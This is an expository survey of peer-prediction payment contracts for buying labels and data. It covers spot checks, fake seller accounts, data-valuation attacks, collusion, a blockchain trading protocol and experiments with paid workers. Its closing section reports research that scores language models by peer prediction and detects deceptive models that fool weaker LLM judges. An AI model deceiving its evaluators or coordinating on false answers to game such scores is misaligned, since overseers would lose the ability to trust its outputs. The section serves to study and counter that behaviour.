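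### Spot checks with and without peer payments

Buyers can often get a few trusted labels, for instance from an expert. Gao and colleagues argue that a buyer who checks some photographs against these labels may do better to pay a fixed sum for each unchecked photograph than to use peer payments for them.

Suppose a unit is worth 20 cents, looking at a photograph costs a seller two cents, and the expert is always right. On a checked photograph, the buyer pays for matching the expert and subtracts chance agreement. An honest seller then expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 units, or six cents, and a seller who reports the sky expects nothing. If the buyer checks a third of the photographs at random, a seller who looks earns an average of two cents more per photograph, which just covers the cost of looking. This holds whatever the other sellers do, so with slightly more checking, honest work is a dominant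 strategy.

If the buyer checks a share p of the photographs and uses peer payments on the rest, honest sellers earn 6p + 3.6(1 − p) − 2 cents per photograph, after the cost of looking. If everyone reports the sky, they earn 10(1 − p) cents. Honest work pays more only if p is above 68%, twice as much checking as without peer payments. To get a single seller to stop reporting the sky while the others continue, the buyer would have to check 75%.

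Gao and colleagues prove that this ranking holds whenever reporting the cue is an equilibrium and pays every seller more than honesty would if looking took no effort and the buyer checked nothing. They show that the contracts they knew of at the time, including those that subtract the agreement expected by chance, meet this condition when the cue takes no effort to observe, every seller sees the same cue, and each of its values is equally likely. They also report that a system with spot checks and no peer payments worked well over three years in a large class.

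How widely this result applies depends mostly on how often sellers agree about the cue. Suppose the best cue available is whether a photograph looks professional, and sellers agree about that only 60% of the time. Reporting the cue then earns 0.1 units, less than the 0.18 for reporting birds. With peer payments, the buyer has to check only about 9% of the photographs to make honesty pay more, compared with 33% without them. In this example, the buyer would have to check the same share with or without peer payments if sellers agreed on the cue as often as they agree on the birds, which is 68% of the time.

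The comparison also requires spot checks alone to make honesty a dominant strategy, but requires the mixed contract to make it the best-paid equilibrium. If the buyer only wanted honesty to be *an* equilibrium, the mixed contract would need no checks here, because peer payments of 3.6 cents already exceed the cost of looking. That goal would be reasonable if the sellers had no way to settle on a cue, but risky if there were an obvious one.

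Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply directly to Gao and colleagues in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They rate a peer-prediction contract by the share of items that an ideal spot checker would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. In their simulations, 50 sellers each label 50 items with one of four labels, and the buyer pays them according to their rank. At an effort of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, correlated agreement matches checking slightly less than 50% of the items, and paying for simple agreement matches checking more than 60%. At low effort, peer scores match checking a much smaller share, because the reports each seller is compared with are then mostly noise.

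Xu and colleagues object to three of Gao and colleagues' assumptions: that payments add up item by item, that the reward for a checked item is fixed, and that sellers who make no effort all see the same cue. The second objection seems weak. If the buyer used spot checks alone, raising the unit from 20 cents to two dollars would cut the necessary checks from one photograph in three to one in 30. Under the mixed contract, the buyer would have to check more than half the photographs however large the unit, because raising it would also raise the reward for reporting the sky. Spot checks alone would therefore still require fewer checks than the mixed contract.

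The third matters more, and the simulations don't test it. The simulated sellers report whatever they see, and those who make no effort draw independent random labels, so nobody can coordinate on a cue. Paying by rank doesn't solve the problem either. If the total prize is fixed, sellers who all report the sky share it equally and avoid the work. Xu and colleagues accept that cues that take little effort to observe are potentially a very strong criticism. Their example is people who judge a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, because checking whether the answers are true takes longer.

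A buyer can also combine the two methods in a way that avoids the trap. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues to arrange sellers in layers. The buyer checks the top layer against trusted labels and pays each lower layer for agreeing with the layer above. Sellers in the top layer have to be honest, so those in the second layer face honest peers and gain nothing by basing their reports on the sky. The same reasoning applies to each layer below, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. But sellers have to know which layer they are in, and those in each lower layer have to trust that the incentives work on the layer above.

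### One seller with several accounts

One person with two seller accounts can make their reports match without coordinating with another seller. That person can invent a label for each photograph and submit it from both accounts, which will then agree perfectly. Giving each account the photographs in a different random order doesn't prevent this, because the person can see both lists.

Suppose ten accounts label the same photographs, the unit is worth 11.1 cents, and one person controls two of the accounts. The buyer picks each account's peer at random from the other nine. The table shows what that person can expect per photograph if the other sellers are honest.

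| What the person does | Payment to both accounts | Cost of looking | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks once and submits the label twice | 4.8 cents | 2 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Invents a label and submits it twice | 1.2 cents | 0 | 1.2 cents |

Copying a real label earns the most here because most of the peers are still honest. The buyer receives some genuine work but pays more than twice its cost, and then counts one observation as two. Jurca and Faltings' collusion-resistant payments are designed to make the reports from one person's fake accounts reflect that person's combined experience.

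If a contract scores sellers against their peers, the buyer needs to know that they are different people. This applies to the payments for matching labels, the squared-gap contract, and the payments for whole datasets. A contract that scores sellers against true answers is safer, since a second account can't change those answers. But if the contract never charges sellers, extra accounts can be profitable even without data, as with the payments for whole datasets.

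The buyer can look for copies by checking how often accounts agree. Two careful sellers should agree on about 68 of 100 photographs, give or take five, so two accounts that agree on all 100 would stand out. A seller could disguise the copy by flipping 32 of its labels at random, but this would cut that account's expected payment against an honest peer by almost two thirds, from 0.18 to 0.065 units. The second account would still be profitable.

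### Splitting and copying data

False names also affect payments that depend on how much each dataset adds to a model. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with Shapley values. Two sellers' datasets are worth one unit together and nothing apart, so each seller gets 1/2. If the first seller splits its data between two accounts, and the data are worth nothing unless all three accounts' parts are combined, each account gets 1/3. The first seller then gets 2/3 for the same data.

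They conclude that no payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and remove the incentive to use false names. Each additional account brings in less than the one before, so even a small cost per account limits how many are worth opening. If an extra account costs 5% of what the data are worth, the seller in this example gains from a second and a third account but not from a fourth. Under a different formula, the Banzhaf value, the seller in this example gains nothing from splitting, but the payments don't generally add up to the value of the data.

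Burnat and Davidson's own solution is to base payments on the values of groups of records instead of accounts. The buyer groups records that appear to be copies or close variants and keeps a limited amount of data from each group. In their experiments with artificial data, a seller who spread duplicates and near-duplicates over several accounts got 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times with grouping.

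The buyer has to decide how similar two records must be to count as copies. A standard that is too loose merges the data of honest sellers who happen to have similar records, while one that is too strict misses lightly edited copies. The right standard also differs between images and text.

Grouping doesn't help when a seller divides a dataset into parts that don't overlap, as in the example with 1/3 each, because nothing in the records links the accounts. The buyer needs other evidence, such as identity documents, payment details or similar behaviour. Burnat and Davidson also describe 2025 work by Lee and colleagues on group payments that resist "shell companies", the extra identities a seller creates to split up a fixed dataset. They consider this method complementary to their own, which handles altered data.

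Verified identities wouldn't stop every attack on these payments. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies sellers who keep their data and send only the results of training on them. To calculate Shapley values, the buyer asks for models trained on different parts of the data. A seller can secretly use more data than the buyer asked for or spoil the data, whichever raises its measured contribution. With a single account, this increased the attacker's Shapley value by 77% on average. A buyer who receives the data can prevent this attack by training the models itself.

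### Sellers who gain from the answer

So far, sellers have cared only about their payment and their costs. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) considers sellers who also gain from what the buyer concludes. In its main example, customers of an internet service report whether it was fast enough, and each gets a refund of R times the share of customers who say it was too slow. Without further payments, a customer who cares only about money always says it was too slow.

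One design adds a peer payment. If a customer's report matches a randomly chosen peer's, the customer gets α(1/F − 1), where F is how common that answer is among other customers' reports on similar services. If the reports differ, the customer loses α. Matching on a rare answer therefore pays more.

With n customers, one false complaint raises the share of complaints by 1/n and the liar's own refund by R/n. Let P(good) be the probability that a peer had good service, and P(good | good) the same probability for a customer who had good service. Lying costs that customer αδ in expected peer payments, where

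δ = P(good | good)/P(good) − P(bad | good)/P(bad).

Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium if

α > R/(nδ).

Suppose there are 100 customers, the largest refund is 50 dollars, and 80% of customers have good service. If a customer with good service expects 85% of the others to have good service too, δ is 0.85/0.8 − 0.15/0.2 = 0.3125. A customer gains 50 cents by lying, so α must be above 1.60 dollars. Honest customers then get an average of about 10.40 dollars each, including the refund, while the company would have paid each customer 50 dollars if everyone had complained.

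The buyer doesn't need to know δ exactly. Underestimating it only makes α larger than necessary, while overestimating it can leave a small gain from lying. The required α falls as the number of customers grows, because each customer has less influence on the result. Peer payments are therefore a cheaper defence in a large survey than when there are only a few sellers.

But everybody complaining is still an equilibrium, and a more attractive one than honesty, because the peer payments are then zero and each customer gets the full 50 dollars. Goel and colleagues prove that no contract with this equilibrium can make honesty pay more unless the company spends more than the full refund.

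A few customers who are honest regardless of the money can break this equilibrium, even if the company doesn't know who they are. If 10% are honest and the rest complain, an honest report of good service is rare, and matching on it pays well. In the example, α must then be above about 7.40 dollars instead of 1.60. The other customers only need to believe that these honest people exist.

Goel and colleagues tested the costs on records of 5,825 web services from 339 observers. The observers' measurements stood in for what customers would have seen, so the test shows how much the company could save, not whether people would be honest. With about 40 customers per service, the savings were close to those the company would make if everyone were honest without any peer payments. The analysis assumes that all customers gain from the same lie and that the refund rises steadily with the share of complaints.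 They say that a refund paid only above some threshold gives different results.

Measurements are harder to protect than yes-or-no answers, because sellers can tell small lies. Suppose the three laboratories have the contract that pays 500 dollars minus 400 times the squared gap, and a factory owner offers each of them 1,200 dollars for every unit the average falls. A laboratory that lowers its report by s gains 400s dollars from the factory owner and loses 400s² dollars under the contract. It earns the most, an extra 100 dollars, by lowering its report by half a unit. A larger deduction would make the profitable lie smaller but wouldn't remove it. If the others also lower their reports, the laboratory does best by reporting half a unit below them, so the reports would keep falling until they reached the lowest figure the buyer would believe.

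Laboratories lose less money by misreporting if they collude. If one laboratory lowers its report by one unit, it loses 400 dollars in peer payments and lowers the average by a third of a unit. If two do it together, they lose only 100 dollars each and lower the average by two thirds of a unit, while the honest laboratory loses 400 dollars. If all three do it, none of them loses anything.

### Changing what the sellers measure

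Someone with an interest in the result can distort it without bribing the sellers, by changing what they measure. For example, companies that sell carbon credits pay landowners for carbon stored in the soil, and sensors tend to overestimate the carbon in dry soil. A landowner can dry the site before the measurement, and every seller will then honestly report a figure that is too high.

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remedy depends on whether the sensors react differently to drying. If they all react by the same amount, the readings are the same as if the soil held more carbon. A payment based only on the reports then can't deter the landowner without also punishing landowners who really have more carbon.

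If the sensors react differently to drying, the buyer can work out both the carbon and the drying. Suppose each unit of drying raises one sensor's reading by 1 and another's by 0.2. Readings of 25 and 21 then imply five units of drying and a true carbon value of 20. With more than two sensors and random errors, the buyer can estimate the carbon and the drying by weighted least squares. If the buyer credits the landowner for the estimated carbon, the landowner gains nothing on average from drying. The buyer can also fine the landowner when the estimated drying is high.

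Song and colleagues trained eight models on 37,280 measurements of European soil and simulated the effect of moisture. In the test with the strongest manipulation, the usual ways of combining readings overstated the carbon by 31% to 57%, while their estimate was 1.3% too low on average. But their estimate was less accurate when nobody manipulated the soil, with an average error of 57%, compared with 24% for a weighted average. They had no measurements of the same soil both wet and dry, so the simulated moisture may not match what happens in a field.

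The method protects against the landowner but not against all the sellers together, because if they all shift their reports in the same way, the change looks like more carbon. Song and colleagues conclude that the reports must stay sealed until everyone has submitted and that the buyer must be able to rule out false identities.

### A buyer who might not pay

All these contracts depend on the buyer calculating the payments correctly and paying them. A buyer of data has an unusual opportunity to cheat, because it can read the file, keep a copy and claim that the data were worthless. Sellers can't easily prove otherwise when nobody knows the true answers. They could use a trusted intermediary, but it would see everyone's data.

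*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) presents a protocol that needs no intermediary. In its example, a medical company buys labels for difficult images from two hospitals. The protocol uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it according to fixed rules. It also uses commitments, which keep a message hidden until its sender reveals it and prevent the sender from changing it in the meantime.

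1. The company and the hospitals agree on a payment formula and pay deposits into the smart contract.
2. The company sends each hospital the images in a separate random order and publishes a commitment to each list.
3. Each hospital labels the images, encrypts its list and labels, and sends the locked file to the company. It also publishes commitments to the file and to the key.
4. The hospitals calculate the payments together using secure multi-party computation, a technique that gives them the result without showing either hospital the other's labels. Both submit the result to the smart contract.
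5. The hospitals publish their keys, and the company opens the files.
6. If a key doesn't work, the images don't match or the payment is wrong, the company can object. The smart contract then examines the evidence, and whoever is in the wrong loses their deposit. If the company doesn't object in time, the smart contract pays the hospitals.

The company can't read the labels before the price is fixed, and it can't lower the price afterwards. It would lose its deposit if it made a false objection, and the deposit has to be large enough to make objecting falsely worse than paying. The hospitals would lose their deposits if they submitted different results or withheld their keys. The payment is a fixed sum plus a multiple of a peer score, such as agreement minus chance agreement, so the hospitals have the same reason to label honestly as in an ordinary peer-prediction contract.

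Kong and colleagues prove that following the protocol is the only equilibrium in which no group can gain by changing its behaviour together at any stage. The proof requires that the hospitals don't know each other's identity before they submit their labels, since they could otherwise agree to answer "benign" for every second image on a common list. It also requires that nobody can arrange reliable side payments afterwards. Each hospital must value the secrecy of its labels more than the cost of the joint calculation, or the hospitals might show each other their labels instead. Finally, breaking the encryption must cost more than all the deposits together.

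Anonymity doesn't stop the hospitals from using an easy-to-spot cue that both can see in the images. Another weakness, which Kong and colleagues acknowledge, is that one irrational hospital can harm the others. If it submits the wrong payment, the results don't match and every hospital loses its deposit.

The company might also pose as one of the hospitals. It could submit random labels under the false name, so that the real hospital's peer score would average zero. The company would then owe the real hospital only the fixed part of the payment for its labels. The protocol removes the need to trust an intermediary with the data, but somebody still has to verify who the traders are.

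## Noise in the payments and the behaviour of paid participants

Nearly all the guarantees so far concern a seller's average payment and assume the seller cares only about that average. Any single payment also depends on luck, which can hide the difference between good and bad work. Real people may also respond to a payment formula in ways the proofs don't allow for.

### How often a guesser beats a careful seller

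Suppose the buyer pays for matches with honest peers in the balanced pile. A careful seller matches on 68% of the photographs and a guesser on 50%. After ten photographs, the careful seller has fewer matches than the guesser 14% of the time and the same number 13% of the time. After 100, the careful seller has fewer matches only 0.3% of the time.

Harder tasks need far more photographs. If sellers are right only 60% of the time, a careful seller is still behind a guesser 36% of the time after 100 photographs. Subtracting chance agreement also adds noise, because each score then depends on two comparisons instead of one. When sellers are right 80% of the time, the subtraction raises the careful seller's risk of being behind the guesser after 100 scores from 0.3% to 3%. For the determinant payment, Aznag and colleagues show that the buyer can lower the variance further by sometimes stopping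 before the sellers have labelled every item.

In *High-Effort Crowds*, Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023) measure this problem with what they call sensitivity, the rate at which a seller's expected score rises with effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. If effort is the share of photographs a seller looks at, simple agreement in the balanced pile has a sensitivity of 1.2 for ten photographs and 3.9 for 100.

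Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, ask whether the payments people actually receive reflect the quality of their reports. In the balanced pile, that depends on how different the sellers are. If half of them are careful and half guess, the correlation between being careful and the number of matches is 0.51 after ten photographs and 0.88 after 100. If half are right 80% of the time and half 75%, the correlation between accuracy and matches is only 0.30 after 100 photographs, even when all the peers are right 80% of the time. A buyer could use the number of matches to catch guessers, but would often reward the wrong seller when choosing between two good ones.

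According to *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, Burrell and Schoenebeck tested existing mechanisms on real data and on simulated graders, and found that the standard versions did not accurately reflect the simulated graders' effort. A contract can therefore pay more for honesty on average and still seem unfair to participants.

### Sellers who dislike risk

Dislike of risk can make a seller lie as well as refuse a contract. In the pile where 10% of the photographs show a bird, the quadratic rule paid 64 cents for agreeing that there is a bird, 27 cents for agreeing that there is none, and nothing for disagreeing. A seller who sees a bird expects about 25 cents from reporting it and 17 cents from reporting no bird.

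Suppose the seller values each payment by its square root, a common model of risk aversion. Such a seller likes a guaranteed 25 cents as much as a 50% chance of a dollar. On this scale, reporting the bird is worth 3.1 and denying it is worth 3.2, because denial is more likely to earn something. Few people would worry about 64 cents, but this seller would still lie if every payment were 1,000 times larger.

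Other sellers care about reaching a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of students who want a certain letter grade and care little about their exact score. A student just below the cutoff may prefer a gamble that lowers their expected score but gives them a better chance of reaching the grade.

### Payments that cannot go below zero

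For each photograph in the balanced pile, the cheapest contract either paid the seller 5.6 cents or charged the seller 5.6 cents. The average payment was two cents, equal to the cost of the work. Without negative payments, the average rose to 7.6 cents. Much of this extra cost disappears if the seller labels a batch and the buyer settles once at the end.

Suppose the buyer adds up each seller's gains and losses over the batch and cancels any debt. This helps guessers more than careful sellers, so the buyer has to raise the stakes to make it worthwhile for sellers to look at the photographs. A careful seller then receives an average of 3.0 cents per photograph for a batch of ten, but only 2.25 cents for a batch of 100. A buyer of labels can therefore avoid negative payments at little extra cost.

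The buyer's cost also depends on how much the score rises with effort. In an example from Zhang and Schoenebeck, full effort costs a seller 10 dollars and earns an average score of 10, while 90% of full effort costs 9 dollars and earns 9.9. The buyer must therefore pay at least 10 dollars per point to make full effort worthwhile. If the lowest possible score is zero and payments can't be negative, this comes to an average of 100 dollars per seller, ten times the cost of the work.

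A buyer can also save money by comparing sellers less often, since every comparison requires a second label. Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, find that if payments can't be negative and the firm can commit to revealing the other workers' messages truthfully, the best contract compares workers with an arbitrarily small probability. If the firm can hide those messages, it must compare workers more often. Rare comparisons must carry large rewards to have any effect, so they make a seller's income even less predictable.

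### Paying by rank

In a tournament, the buyer ranks sellers by their scores and pays fixed prizes to the top scorers. No payment is negative, and the buyer knows the total in advance. Sellers benefit from careful work because it raises their chance of a high rank, even if it raises their scores only slightly.

Zhang and Schoenebeck work out the cheapest prizes for a large group of identical, risk-neutral sellers whose scores are normally distributed. Giving everything to the winner creates the most incentive per dollar, but the prize that induces the right effort may be too small to compensate sellers for that effort. In their example, ten sellers each put in 10 dollars' worth of effort to compete for 80 dollars, so they lose 2 dollars each on average. A bigger single prize would change how hard they work, so the buyer should divide a larger sum equally among several top sellers.

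Tournaments can reward lies that make a score more variable. Suppose 50 sellers compete for one prize, and honest scores have a standard deviation of one point. If all the sellers are honest, each wins 2% of the time. A seller whose lie lowers their average score by half a point but doubles its standard deviation would win about 9% of the time.

Zhang and Schoenebeck address this by adding random noise to everyone's score. The noise makes the extra variation from the lie relatively small, but the liar's average score is still lower. They prove that enough noise makes honesty the best strategy, as long as every lie lowers the expected score. In the example, the noise would need a standard deviation more than five times that of the honest scores, which would make the ranking much less sensitive to effort.

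Their simulations suggest that such damaging lies are uncommon under most standard scores. They simulated 52 sellers who each labelled 100 of 1,000 items, with error rates estimated from two real datasets. Even with the noise needed for honesty, tournaments cost much less than payments proportional to the score at almost every level of effort. They assumed that sellers don't mind risk. A contest with one prize and 52 entrants leaves 51 people unpaid, so a buyer who wants them to return should probably divide the prize money among more of them.

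### Making honesty better at every level

A stronger remedy is to guarantee that no lie gives a seller a better chance of reaching any given payment, which Chen and colleagues prove for rankings. Honesty then remains best even if the buyer pays a bonus above a threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues call this property stochastically dominant truthfulness, and most payments for labels don't have it.

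The **peer truth serum**, for example, pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common the label is. In the pile with rare birds, honest sellers report a bird in 26% of the photographs, so a match on "bird" pays 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 units and a match on "no bird" pays 1/0.74 ≈ 1.4. Two honest sellers both report a bird in 10% of the photographs, but a seller who always reports a bird matches an honest peer in 26% of them. Always reporting a bird therefore gives a better chance of the higher payment than honest reporting does, though the average payment is lower.

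Correlated agreement has a different weakness, which is that sellers who mainly want to avoid the worst score do better by labelling blindly. Suppose two sellers label two photographs from the balanced pile, and the buyer uses each photograph once for the bonus and once for the deduction. An honest seller gets the lowest possible score about 5% of the time, while a seller who gives both photographs the same label without looking never gets it.

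The buyer can repair any truthful payment with fixed limits by turning it into a lottery for a fixed prize, so that 64 cents becomes a 64% chance of a dollar. The seller who sees a rare bird then has about a 25% chance of winning by reporting it and a 17% chance by denying it. Since the only outcomes are winning and losing, everyone prefers the higher chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Miller and colleagues, who suggested it for sellers who dislike risk.

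Laboratory tests of forecasts support paying in chances of a prize. Healy and Kagel's slides on eliciting beliefs list a 2013 experiment in which a quadratic rule worked better when it paid this way than when it paid in money. In a 2014 experiment, the lottery did as well as a corrected version of the money payments and better than the uncorrected one. Both experiments used events with known outcomes, so they tested the form of payment but not the use of peers.

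The lottery's weakness is the noise it adds to the payments. If the buyer holds one draw for a whole batch in the balanced pile, a careful seller wins with probability 68% and a guesser with probability 50%. The guesser wins while the careful seller loses 16% of the time, however many photographs they label. The buyer can recover some precision by dividing the items into groups, scoring each group separately and holding a draw for each. This multiplies the sensitivity by the square root of the number of groups.

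Zhang and colleagues also designed a contract for two labels, called **enforced agreement**, that doesn't need a lottery:

1. The buyer decides in advance how many times each label should occur in a seller's batch, such as 26 birds in 100 photographs.
2. If the seller reports too many birds, the buyer picks some of these reports at random and changes them to "no bird" for scoring. If there are too few, the buyer changes some of the others to "bird".
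3. The buyer pays for the number of matches between the adjusted labels and a peer's.

This removes the incentive to hide rare birds. If a seller who saw 26 birds hides one, the buyer has to put a "bird" label on another photograph, usually one where the seller saw none. On those two photographs, the expected number of matches with an honest peer falls from 1.17 to 0.83. The proof requires only that seeing a label makes a peer more likely to report it. The proof holds for any numbers the buyer chooses, but not for three or more labels.

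In simulations with 50 sellers and 500 items, Zhang and colleagues combined enforced agreement with a bonus for scores in the top quarter. This cost less than any other combination they tested, and its advantage over proportional payments was greater when the buyer wanted more effort. Since the sellers were simulated, the result doesn't show whether people would understand a contract that changes their answers before scoring them.

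### A game about candy

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism. They recruited American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 1,988 people played 861 games. Each player got $1 plus a bonus of between $0.10 and $1.50, equal to their average reward per round.

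In the story, children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly receives one piece of candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays according to what the other players claim. Players were told in the instructions that they could claim either kind and that nobody could check.

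Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from the pattern of candies and claims. The table shows the four payment rules, with payments in dollars per round.

| Rule | Everyone is honest | Everyone makes the same claim | Games that ended honest | Games that ended in an uninformative pattern |
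|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | At most 5% | About 46% all claimed M&M's |
| Both matches pay the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | Under 4% | 36% all claimed gummy bears |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | None | Under 5% split three to one, 11% random |
| Identical claims pay very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | None | Under 2% all claimed M&M's |

The first two results confirm that people can reach the uninformative equilibria the theory predicts, even without communicating. Under the second rule, many players chose gummy bears because they noticed others were slightly more likely to receive them. The last two rules made coordination harder or less attractive, as intended, but this didn't lead players to report honestly instead. Under the last rule, only 16% of players were honest throughout.

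In a fifth version, people played alone for a fixed 90 cents per round, and two thirds were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer payments may do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. Seeing a table of rewards encourages players to look for a better strategy than telling the truth, which is the easiest answer when the payment is fixed.

The game did not test whether the payments motivate sellers to make an effort, which is the main reason to use these contracts. The players were handed their candy, so they needed no incentive to look at it. With photographs, by contrast, the easiest response to a fixed payment is to guess. Playing repeatedly with the same partners also made coordination easier than it would be for sellers who never see one another's reports.

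### Tests with real work

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014), Faltings, Pu and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers the tedious task of counting the cameras, phones and binoculars in a picture of a crowd. The correct number was 34. The researchers told some workers that such pictures contained an average of 60 devices, which raised the error of the average answer from 1.1 to 5.6. Hiring more workers wouldn't fix this kind of error, because their answers are all biased in the same direction.

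The researchers then tried several payments, each worth about five cents on average, including the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching a less common answer. For example, if 30% of earlier answers are 60 and 2% are 34, a match on 34 pays 15 times as much as a match on 60. Workers therefore gain by departing from the suggested number, but only if they expect another worker to get the same count. The researchers report that this payment corrected the bias and improved accuracy by up to 80%. They replaced the exact formula with approximate payments because it was hard to explain.

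Simpler payments have also worked. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways to motivate workers, from personal appeals to penalties for disagreement, and found that financial incentives worked better than motivational messages. According to Faltings and colleagues, the schemes based on agreement did best. They also describe a 2013 experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer. In both studies, the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no popular answer to default to.

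The Bayesian Truth Serum has had some success with sensitive questions. Gao and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which psychologists reported whether they had used questionable research practices. More admitted using them under the truth serum than in the control group. The difference doesn't prove that the answers were true, but people rarely have a reason to confess falsely.

These results seem to contradict those of the candy game, but the experiments differ in several ways. Faltings and colleagues point out that the candy game required little effort and its repeated rounds are far from normal crowd work. Their own workers had to count, had no partners to learn from, and had nothing obvious to coordinate on except the number 60, which paid badly. The candy game also measured honesty about a known fact, while their experiment measured accuracy. Together, the experiments suggest that peer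 payments can motivate work on one-off tasks but may encourage gaming when people meet repeatedly and can see one another's reports.

The peer truth serum also has a bad equilibrium, in which everyone reports the same very rare answer. Faltings and colleagues suggest calculating the answer frequencies from a group of similar tasks and keeping them secret. Radanovic et al. (2016) prove that, in a version based on the current batch of reports, participants earn nothing on average if they all give the same answer.

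People also coordinate outside experiments, including in classrooms. de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, observed students giving every submission the maximum grade, which earns them all top marks if the teacher averages the grades. A peer payment would have to outweigh that benefit. According to *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, peer-prediction mechanisms also usually make assumptions that are too restrictive for most practical peer-grading systems.

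There seems to be no documented case of a working data market that pays its sellers under a peer-prediction contract. The evidence on how people respond to these contracts comes from games, surveys, classes and small online tasks, where the stakes ranged from a few cents to a grade. Nobody appears to have tested the contracts on hospitals or laboratories that sell whole datasets and would have the money and staff to look for a profitable lie.

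### Scoring language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when no reliable judge is available. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the later probability minus the logarithm of the earlier one.

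If the expert first gives the target answer a probability of 20% and raises it to 50% after reading the other answer, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If the other answer is misleading and the expert lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. Chen, Shen and Zheng use the same logarithmic score for datasets, but their forecasts come from a statistical model instead of an expert.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Experiments on questions from 85 domains used experts with as few as 135 million parameters and models with up to 405 billion. Language models asked to judge the answers directly, which is the usual alternative, did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the model was over 100 times larger than the expert.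 A likely reason is that the peer score depends on whether an answer helps to predict what other models wrote, not on whether it persuades a judge.

Qiu and colleagues also retrained an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made less truthful. They used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained the model to prefer the better ones. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even with the smallest expert.

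The score still measures a kind of agreement, so if most of the models give the same false answer, that answer predicts the others well and scores highly. Models with similar training data may share many mistakes, as may laboratories that use the same batch of reagent. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium, but only for models that either report their own answer or transform it. The proof doesn't cover models that coordinate on some other feature of the question.

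A language model also differs from a seller because it doesn't spend money to collect data, can't refuse the contract and has no use for a payment. In training, the score determines which answers the model becomes more likely to give, so an equilibrium describes where training might settle. The experiments therefore show that a peer score can distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones and can serve as a training signal. They don't test whether a payment would cover a seller's costs, or whether a person who understood the formula would choose to be honest.
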